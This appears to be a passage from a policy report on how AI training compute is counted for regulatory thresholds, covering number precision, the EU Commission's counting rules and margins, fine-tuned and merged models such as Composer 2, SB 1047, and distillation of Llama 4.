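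An outsider who applied Epoch AI's usual 30–50% utilization to the 8-bit rating would get 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly two to three times the count from active parameters. The 16-bit rating would give 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That range includes the right answer, but only because the low rating happens to offset the low utilization.

### Plain counts and bit-weighted ratings

Executive Order 14110 set its threshold in "integer or floating-point operations", and California's SB 53 uses the same phrase. Without the word "integer", a developer could train with whole numbers and report almost no floating-point operations. The phrase does not mention the number of bits, so multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as one operation, just as multiplying two 32-bit numbers does. The European Commission's guidelines explicitly tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision.

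US export controls on chips take the number of bits into account. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, revised the performance test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), partly to simplify the calculation. The test multiplies a chip's dense rating, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. For the H100 the result is almost the same in both formats:

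- 16-bit: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 2023 rule set its main threshold at 4,800, which a chip could reach with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. A chip maker therefore gains nothing by quoting one format instead of the other.

The product is less stable on newer chips. According to Nvidia, 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit on the GB200, which keeps the product constant, but six times as fast on the GB300. The B300, the chip in the GB300, has a product of 36,000 at 16 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits, based on the ratings given earlier. For Rubin, the product is 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 4 bits. Nvidia has put extra effort into 4-bit speed, so the choice of format matters again.

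An earlier US formula for rating computers also took the number of bits into account. The government replaced it in 2006 because it had not kept up with changes in computer design, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The main complaint was that it did not distinguish ordinary computers from specialized high-performance machines. The replacement counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, so it would miss nearly all of today's AI training.

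### Should a training threshold weight operations by precision?

Weighting would help most when an outsider knows the chip-hours but not the number format. For DeepSeek-V3, multiplying each ceiling by the number of bits in its format gives about 1.5 × 10^26 in both cases, so the cloud company would not have to guess the format. A weighted total would also follow cost more closely. As developers move to narrower formats, the same spending buys more operations, so an unweighted threshold becomes cheaper to reach.

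When the count is based on the model's design, the plain count has the advantage because it needs only the numbers of parameters and tokens. A weighted count also needs the share of operations in each format. Regulators would have to decide whether an NVFP4 number has 4 bits or 4.5, and how to treat an 8-bit multiplication whose result is added to a 32-bit sum.

The bigger problem is that the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a model learns. A weighted count would treat a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, but the training results suggest a much smaller discount. The 2020 scaling-law paper found that loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of compute. On that curve, 1.2% of extra loss is equivalent to removing about a fifth of the run's operations, and 0.25% to removing about 5%. Later scaling laws include a minimum loss that no amount of compute can get below, so the same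 gap corresponds to a larger share of the operations, perhaps a third for a model like the 8B one. These conversions are rough and loss is an imperfect measure of capability, but nothing in the results supports a discount of three-quarters.

A discount that large would also give developers an easy way to get under the threshold. Suppose a 16-bit run takes 2.5 × 10^25 operations. If the developer repeated it in 4-bit and left 15% of the operations at 16 bits, the model might be only slightly worse. The plain count would stay the same, but the weighted total would fall to 9.1 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold.

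So a plain count seems better for a threshold on models, as long as anyone counting from hardware uses the rating for the format used in training. Weighting makes more sense for chips and clusters, because the regulator wants to know what the hardware could do before anyone has chosen a format.

Operations at very low precision may need to be counted differently. Erben and colleagues recommend counting 32-, 16- and 8-bit operations equally because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well. But they make an exception for BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in about one bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Because the additions use about 38 times less energy, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the short formula could fall to 0.16. With DeepSeek-V3's active parameters and tokens, that would give 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below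 the EU's lowest threshold. This exception is based on energy use rather than capability, the basis for equal counting, and by that standard 8-bit operations should also get a discount because they use less energy than 16-bit ones.

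## The European Commission's rules on what to count

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines is the most detailed official counting rule in force. It includes a one-sentence instruction to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, and also covers the harder question of what computation belongs in the total.

The rule interprets Article 51 of the AI Act, under which a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The only hint of what "cumulative" means is in Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, which refers to activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training,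 synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the detailed rules on what to count. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has promised to revise them when necessary, and in late August 2026 its website still offered the July 2025 text. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, the EU amended the Act that year, mainly to deal with missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities, but the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for any standard on general-purpose models. A formal standard is therefore unlikely to replace the guidelines soon.

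### What goes into the total

The general rule is that providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This always includes computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The Commission says a complete list of what to count is not feasible because methods change too quickly, but it settles some cases.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? | Detail |
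|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Both update the parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Not named, but it updates the parameters |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Includes samples the developer discards |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | Even if the model trains on it |
| Training models that are merged into this one or supply its starting parameters | Yes | |
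| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | |
| Training reward models and value functions | No | These score a model's outputs or predict its scores |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | Only if purely diagnostic |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Only if nothing but the lessons carries over |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | |

This list applies to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, which marks a general-purpose model, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. A model can therefore have two correct totals. If a developer uses 9 × 10^22 operations for training and 4 × 10^22 to generate private data, the total under the list is 1.3 × 10^23. Only the training operations count toward the 10^23 threshold, so the model is below it.

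### The lines that are hard to draw

Synthetic data is the hardest to count. Developers often generate many samples and train on the best few. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, and the compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed them all to find the 10. Generating the samples can take more compute than training on the ones kept. If the generating model is as large as the model being trained and one sample in ten is kept, generation takes about 20 operations for every 6 of training.

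The Commission exempts all publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer that collects text from the web often can't tell which of it came from a model, let alone how large that model was. But on a literal reading, the exemption also covers data that the developer generated and then published itself. Such a developer knows how much compute it used to generate the data, so the Commission's reason doesn't apply, yet publishing the data would remove that compute from the total. The main deterrent to publishing is that competitors could use the data too.

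The rule also covers private data generated with another company's model. A developer that buys this data, or generates it through the other company's online service, usually doesn't know how many parameters the model uses, so it has to guess the number and document the guess.

Discarded samples count because they are part of the selection that produced the training data, but failed experiments don't, because they affect the model only through what the researchers learned. An abandoned training run may or may not count. If the developer starts again from scratch with better settings, the abandoned run's computation is left out. If the developer resumes from a saved copy, the operations up to that copy count because they are part of the final model's training. The annex doesn't mention the steps lost after the last saved copy, but by the same reasoning they would be left out.

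The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, because measuring a model does not improve it. But if the developer trains on the transcripts, the computation that produced them would presumably count as synthetic data generation.

The exclusion for teacher and reward models covers only the computation used to train them. The annex doesn't mention the computation used to run them, for example when a reward model scores a rollout, one of the attempts a model makes at a task during reinforcement learning. This computation should count under the general rule, since the scores determine how the parameters change. The Commission gives no reason for excluding the training computation. One good reason would be that a single teacher or reward model can help train many others, and adding its full training computation to each one's total would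 count the same operations repeatedly.

### The Joint Research Centre's framework

The Commission had advice on these questions from a group of outside experts convened by its Joint Research Centre. In their study for the Centre, Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test. A computation counts if the answer to either of two questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
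2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

The second question is meant to separate work useful only to this model from work any developer could reuse. Erben and colleagues apply it to Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI that learned from pairs of better and worse answers. AllenAI collected answers from several models and had another model grade them. The compute used for this is left out because the answers and grades could train any model. Training also required the probabilities that the starting version of Tülu assigned to each answer. The compute used to calculate them counts because they are useless to any other model.

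Computing the probabilities and the training itself took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model, but raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of using compute to measure capability, because a step that takes little compute can make a noticeable difference.

The final guidelines depart from the study in several places, most clearly on synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable data, public or private. They argue that such data resembles human-written text, that an auditor can't establish which model produced it, and that a developer making its own data should not have a higher count than one buying it. These objections are reasonable, but the recital lists synthetic data generation as something to include, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, so the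 Commission could hardly have left it out entirely.

The Commission's guidelines and Erben and colleagues also differ on how to count models built from existing ones. If a developer trains three models with 4 × 10^24 operations each, uses their parameters to start a mixture-of-experts model, and trains that model for another 10^24, the total under the guidelines is 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest starting model and the later training, for a total of 5 × 10^24, because combining models tends to pool their abilities rather than add new ones. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit their rule to hide computation by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule prevents this, although it may overstate what the combined model can do. When the merged models are variants of one base model, Erben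 and colleagues would count the base once and add the extra training of each variant. The guidelines don't address shared bases, but counting the same operations twice would make little sense.

The Commission is more lenient about auxiliary models than Erben and colleagues, who would count the training of an auxiliary model if it and the main model learn from each other during training. The guidelines exclude value functions whether or not they meet this condition, although developers often train them alongside the main model.

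The study's other two rules would have required every provider to calculate the total from both the hardware and the model's design, and to combine the two results using the geometric mean (the square root of their product). In a sample of 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study's draft guidance contradicts the second rule by recommending the harmonic mean. The choice of mean would make no difference for most models, but estimates of 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 have a geometric mean of 1.02 × 10^25 and a harmonic mean of 0.99 × 10^25, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

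Its last rule would have let providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together used less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asked for it. The guidelines contain no such exemption. Under that rule, a model could have crossed the 10^25 threshold without its tracked compute showing it. For example, if a provider tracked 8.5 × 10^24 and left 18% of the total untracked, the total would be 1.04 × 10^25.

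Erben and colleagues also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 to keep the regulator's workload manageable. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the workload was very uncertain. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, but it remains at 10^25.

### Two methods and a 30% margin

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, including the hardware-based and architecture-based formulas in the annex. The European Commission justified the 10^23 threshold with the annex's eight worked examples of models with roughly a billion parameters. An earlier draft included models below 10^23, but the Commission dropped several because academic groups and other non-commercial developers had trained them purely for research.

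The Commission's examples show how much the count depends on the inputs. Training a language model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it used 36 trillion tokens, while training one with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10^22. Another model was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission counts every pass. For an image model that took 200,000 A100-hours to train, the Commission assumes 50% utilization and gets about 10^23 FLOP. At 30%, the bottom of Epoch AI's usual range, the same chip-hours give 6.5 × 10^22, well below the threshold the example is meant to support.

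The annex also appears to contain a mistake in the conditions for using the short formula. A footnote allows it for models whose number of *parameters* is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. At a context of 32,768 tokens, a twelfth is about 2,700, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. The 2020 scaling-law paper that the Commission cites instead compares the model's width with a twelfth of the context length. A provider that followed the footnote could therefore omit the 67% calculated earlier for a width of 4,096, which far exceeds the permitted error.

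The Commission allows an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, in the provider's best judgement, because some estimates have to be made before training is complete. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 is acceptable if the true total is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. A model can therefore cross the 10^25 threshold while its provider has a valid estimate below it.

Under the guidelines, the duty to notify depends on the provider's best estimate, not the top of its range. A provider whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24 doesn't have to notify, but it must record its assumptions and keep monitoring the total. It can't use the margin to report a figure below its best estimate, such as 9 × 10^24 when its best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25. If it later finds that the true figure was above the threshold, it has to notify then. Relying on the margin at all carries some legal risk, because the Act refers to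 the computation actually used and the margin appears only in the non-binding guidelines.

For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the 30% margin includes the threshold. Apertus, at 6.74 × 10^24, is just below this range, because 30% more would be 8.8 × 10^24, still under the threshold.

The margin can also cover a difference in method. The annex excludes recomputed activations, but its hardware formula uses "GPU utilisation" without defining it. A provider that measures every operation its chips perform will include the recomputation, which can add a third to the total. A model with a correct total of 9 × 10^24 would be reported as 1.2 × 10^25. The error is 25% of the reported figure, so both numbers are within the margin, but only the higher one triggers notification. Using model FLOP utilization avoids the problem.

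### When to notify

A provider must estimate the total before its large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. It reports the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes its method.

Erben and colleagues had compared six possible moments for notification. When a developer first plans its infrastructure, 3 to 12 months before training, the estimate of training compute is still very uncertain. At the end of training the count is exact, but the regulator can no longer ask for precautions during the run. They favored notification when the developer commits its computing resources, a few days to two weeks before training starts, which is close to what the Commission chose.

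If the first estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of pre-training as work on the same model, even after release. A model released after 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training would cross the threshold if its developer later used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. A provider might object that the recital covers only computation "prior to deployment". The Commission would presumably answer that an updated version has its own deployment. If another company does the further training, a separate one-third rule determines whether that company becomes the provider of a regulated model.

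### Contesting the presumption

Crossing 10^25 creates a presumption, which the provider can try to rebut when it notifies the Commission. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is not finished, to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission also considers how far the total exceeds the threshold. It does not accept the argument that safety measures have made a capable model harmless, because it regards those measures as part of the provider's duties.

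The systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and it must give the provider a hearing before rejecting them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. A provider that doesn't notify risks a fine, and the Commission can still classify its model as having systemic risk.

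This procedure could matter more as models improve, because the European Commission says the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" will move with the most advanced models. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have a stronger case each year that its model is not high-impact, even if the compute threshold never changes. The effect is similar to the moving threshold Hooker proposed, except that each provider has to argue for it separately.

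### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people in late July. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could be an important source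 if a provider deliberately understated its compute total.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the number of recent safety incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). There is no public sign so far that the Commission has challenged a provider's compute total. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the compute figures.

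## Modified open models: when fine-tuning creates a new regulated model

Anyone can download an open model such as Llama 3 70B and train it further. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on a model's provider, and under Recital 97, fine-tuning can turn one model into another. But the Act does not specify when a company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the result. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes this uncertainty partly to the Act's lack of a clear definition of "model". The European Commission's guidelines address it with a compute test separate from the 10^25 threshold.

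### The one-third rule

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. That new provider must document what it changed, summarize the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. The original developer remains responsible for the original model.

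Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier therefore becomes a provider at a third of that, about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is enough to train the whole model on 5 trillion more tokens, which would cost about $1.5 million at the chip prices Heim and Koessler used. Many companies use methods that need less compute, such as LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This avoids most of the work of calculating parameter corrections, so each token takes about 4 operations per parameter instead of 6, and a modifier could train on 7.5 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold.

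The Commission set the threshold as a share of the original model's training compute because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. Training on another trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 70B and 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter version, but each is a fifteenth of that model's original total. But the threshold is very high for the largest models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is a third of the original total, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could train that model with another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider, even though that is more than the EU's threshold for a model built from scratch.

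If a modification to a systemic-risk model exceeds the threshold, the Commission presumes that the new version also poses systemic risk, and the modifier has to notify the Commission. Its reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

The compute a modifier has to count depends on the original model. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission uses its narrower count, which includes only compute used for parameter updates, so a modifier of Llama 3 70B can leave out the compute it used to generate private synthetic data. A modifier of Llama 3.1 405B probably can't, because the Commission uses the broader count for systemic-risk models.

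Who counts as the modifier can also be unclear, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service without holding the parameters. The Commission decides such cases individually and says control over the parameters may be an important factor.

### When the original total is unknown

When a developer publishes neither its training compute nor enough detail to estimate it, the modifier uses a third of the relevant threshold instead.

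| Original model | One third of its total, in FLOP | Line if the total were unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 (a third of 10^23) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 (a third of 10^25) |

The fallback is cautious because it assumes that the original model only just reached its threshold. For Llama 3 70B, the fallback would be 1/63 of the line calculated from the model's actual training compute, and a modifier would reach it after about 80 billion tokens. If a developer keeps its training compute secret, its customers can therefore become providers by accident much more easily. The law firm Orrick's guide, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), outlines contractual approaches for providers and licensees. A clause requiring the original developer to disclose its training compute would be a useful addition to such a contract.

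### Composer 2: most of the compute came later

Composer 2 is a coding model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open mixture-of-experts model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two further training phases: continued pre-training, mostly on code, and large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

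Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 and confirmed the connection only after users found references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, then said the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute. In a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used its model.

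By Robinson's figure, Cursor used three times the original model's compute, which is nine times the one-third threshold. Some of that compute generated rollouts, which the Commission's narrower count may not include. But Cursor would fall below the threshold only if about 89% of its compute were excluded.

The total is less certain. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot developed K2.5, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Build Fast with AI describes a chart of the compute behind Composer 2.5, a later Cursor model also built on K2.5, in which K2 and the further training for K2.5 have equal shares. That would put K2.5 at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP and Composer 2 at about 2.4 × 10^25. Even if K2.5 took only 3.0 × 10^24, Composer 2 would be at 1.2 × 10^25. A provider has to include the compute behind the parameters it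 starts from, so Composer 2 probably exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold, although Kimi K2.5 appears to be below it.

Cursor could argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, report that the Commission's consultation draft listed coding-only models as an example of narrow models. They object that a model able to write code for banks, hospitals and weapons systems is hardly narrow. The final guidelines treat code as a kind of text and don't include coding among their examples of narrow tasks, which makes Cursor's argument harder to make.

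### SB 1047's test in operations and dollars

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which was vetoed, set fixed thresholds for when fine-tuning would create a new regulated model. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. If another company fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, the result would have counted as a new covered model, with that company as its developer.

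A model with less fine-tuning could be a "covered model derivative", and the bill required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing mass casualties or similar harm. Read literally, however, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for less would not have qualified. This may be a drafting mistake, since the bill also required developers to assess the risks of later modifications.

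For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold was 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's one-third. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, it would have been 3%. The cost condition could have raised the threshold over time. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so if prices fell by more than half, a company could exceed that number of operations without spending $10 million.

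Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out a larger gap. The fine-tuning clause applied only if the starting model was already covered. A company could have taken Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and trained it with another 9 × 10^25. On their reading, the bill would not have covered the resulting model, despite its total of 1.28 × 10^26. SB 53, which California passed a year later, includes subsequent fine-tuning in the total.

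### Several modifiers in turn

Suppose three companies modify Llama 3 70B one after another, each using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Stage | Running total, in FLOP | Is this stage above a third of the original? | Is the running total above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | – | No |
| Company A | 8.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Company B | 1.03 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
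| Company C | 1.23 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

If the Commission assesses each modification separately, none of the three companies becomes a provider. If it adds the stages together, company B has to notify. The guidelines can be read either way. The annex counts the compute behind reused parameters toward a model's total, so the Act's presumption of systemic risk arguably applies to the last two versions, but under the one-third rule no modifier has the corresponding duties. The Commission could still decide that one of the companies had changed the model significantly, since the one-third threshold is only indicative.

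The guidelines also don't specify which model in such a chain counts as the "original model". If company B can treat company A's version as the original, company B's limit rises from 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the original model is close to the threshold, a single modification by another company can take it past the threshold without either company having to notify. A developer that adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to its own model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP has to notify. If another company adds the same amount, neither has to, because the addition is only a sixth of the original compute, below the one-third cutoff for modifiers. The same can happen with any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

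According to Hacker and Holweg, the consultation draft would also have made a modifier a provider if its training took the combined total past 10^25 for the first time. They approved of this provision because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the duties by dividing the work among themselves. The Commission's final rules for modifiers do not include it.

Adding up the compute from every stage can also be unfair. A company that added 1% to the compute of a model just under 10^25 FLOP could take on every systemic-risk duty for a model that others had almost entirely trained. It would also need compute figures from everyone who had worked on the model before.

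### Counting fine-tuning only above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a middle course in which fine-tuning counts toward a compute threshold only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either in one run or in aggregate. Their 15% threshold determines what goes into the total, while the EU uses its one-third threshold to determine who the provider is. Their proposal was for Executive Order 14110, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

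The 15% is roughly the smallest increase in compute with a detectable effect. Using data from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how performance depends on model size and data, they put the random variation in a model's loss at about 1%. A drop of 2% is therefore unlikely to be chance. They assume that loss falls as the 0.15 power of compute, so a 2% drop requires the original compute multiplied by:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

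That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up. The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling-law paper, the same drop would take about 50% more compute, and even the EU's one-third threshold would be too low to guarantee a detectable change.

In the chain of three companies, the proposal would count company A's training, which is 32% of the original, and company B would again cross 10^25. Splitting the work into smaller pieces wouldn't keep it from being counted, provided that "aggregate" includes training by different companies. However, the count would jump at 15%. A model at 9.5 × 10^25 that received 14% more training would still be counted as 9.5 × 10^25, while 16% more would raise the count to 1.1 × 10^26.

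Their reasons for ignoring smaller amounts are practical. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, too many for regulators to track. By contrast, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 15% of the compute of a 10^26-operation training run would cost over $15 million, which only large organizations could afford.

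### Cheap changes with large effects

The main objection to any such threshold is that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior a great deal. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which minimal fine-tuning makes a model behave in significantly different and unexpected ways. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that one method, UL2R, can drastically improve performance on some tasks with 0.1–1% of the pre-training compute. For Llama 3 70B, 1% is 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 33 times below the EU's threshold.

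Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add a "consequence scan", a structured check of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found major risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally raise no concerns, while fine-tuning on hate speech would. The scan could catch dangerous changes that use little compute, but every modifier would have to carry one out, and someone who removed safeguards on purpose would be unlikely to report the result.

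The case against regulating more modifiers is that there are so many. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note that modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, and that many don't know enough about the underlying model to test it properly. They expect that the original developers will need duties to reduce the risks of later modification, and would directly regulate only those modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The European Commission also wants modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

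Lowering the compute threshold would barely answer the objection. A 1% threshold could burden thousands of small developers without covering someone who removed a model's safeguards with 0.01%. Duties on the original developer are more promising, because it can test how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards before releasing the parameters. But in the EU those duties apply only to systemic-risk models. Llama 3 70B is below 10^25 FLOP, so unless the Commission designated it, neither Meta nor a company that removed its safeguards with little compute would have to assess systemic risk.

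## Llama 4 and its teacher: distillation

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's parameters. In distillation, a developer instead trains a new model, called the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a student that took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The training compute of its teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Maverick therefore exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the teacher's compute is included in its total.

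### Learning from probabilities and from text

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary training compares these probabilities with a hard target, which gives 100% to the token that actually comes next and zero to every other token. If the text is "She poured a cup of tea", the hard target for the last word gives 100% to "tea", while a teacher model might give 50% to "tea", 35% to "coffee" and almost nothing to "gravel". One form of distillation trains the student model to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities, called the soft target.

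Training changes the student's score for each token in proportion to the gap between the target's probability and the student's. If the student gives "coffee" 10%, the hard target pushes that down because coffee is not the next word in this sentence, while the soft target pushes it up towards the teacher's 35%. From ordinary text, the student would need many similar sentences to learn how often people pour tea and how often coffee, but the teacher has already learned this and supplies it in one example. The student uses about 6 operations per active parameter for each token with either target, so it learns more per operation from the soft one.

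Matching probabilities requires close access to the teacher, usually including its parameters. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 16 bits per probability, storing the full list of probabilities takes 200 kilobytes per token of text, or more than 4 million terabytes for a training set of Maverick's size. A developer therefore has to store only the largest probabilities or run the teacher while the student trains.

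The other form of distillation trains the student on text the teacher generated. The student doesn't learn from the teacher's probabilities, but the method works with any model that developers can query online. This text can include reasoning steps that people usually leave out, and the developer can discard wrong answers.

Distillation worked well with DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In its January 2025 paper, DeepSeek describes fine-tuning six smaller open models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. The student based on Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, against 79.8% for R1 itself. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, scored 47.0%.

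If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student was trained on each one twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.04% of the roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the original Qwen model. Generating the samples with R1 would have taken about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, plus the compute for any discarded ones. Neither amount would noticeably change the student's total.

### How much compute a teacher saves

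Epoch AI gives DistilBERT, a student model from 2019, as an early example. It kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed as its teacher.

Pistillo and Villalobos treat distillation as one kind of "model reuse", along with two methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained agent helps a new one learn the same task, and the new agent may outperform its teacher. In one experiment they cite, the new agent matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation, which reuses earlier agents in other ways, reduced compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 when it was to beat it. From these results and the sizes of distilled models, they conclude that reuse can reduce compute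 by up to about a factor of ten.

For language models, a tenfold saving is probably too high as a general figure. In the one comparison they give between models trained with and without a teacher, the best distilled models reached the same performance with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Their larger figures mostly compare a student with its teacher. Orca, for instance, learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, but that is a tenfold saving only if Orca is as capable as ChatGPT.

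### Counting Maverick and Behemoth

Both Llama 4 models are mixtures of experts, so the short formula uses their active parameters. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives 17 billion for Maverick and 288 billion for Behemoth, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later compilation of the public figures, has the same number for Behemoth. Maverick's training data came to about 22 trillion tokens, according to the model card that Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes:

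- Maverick: 6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (2.2 × 10^13) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- Behemoth: 6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta did not publish a total operation count for Maverick, but it reported 2.38 million H100-hours. That works out to about 262 trillion useful operations per second per chip, which is plausible for a mixture-of-experts model.

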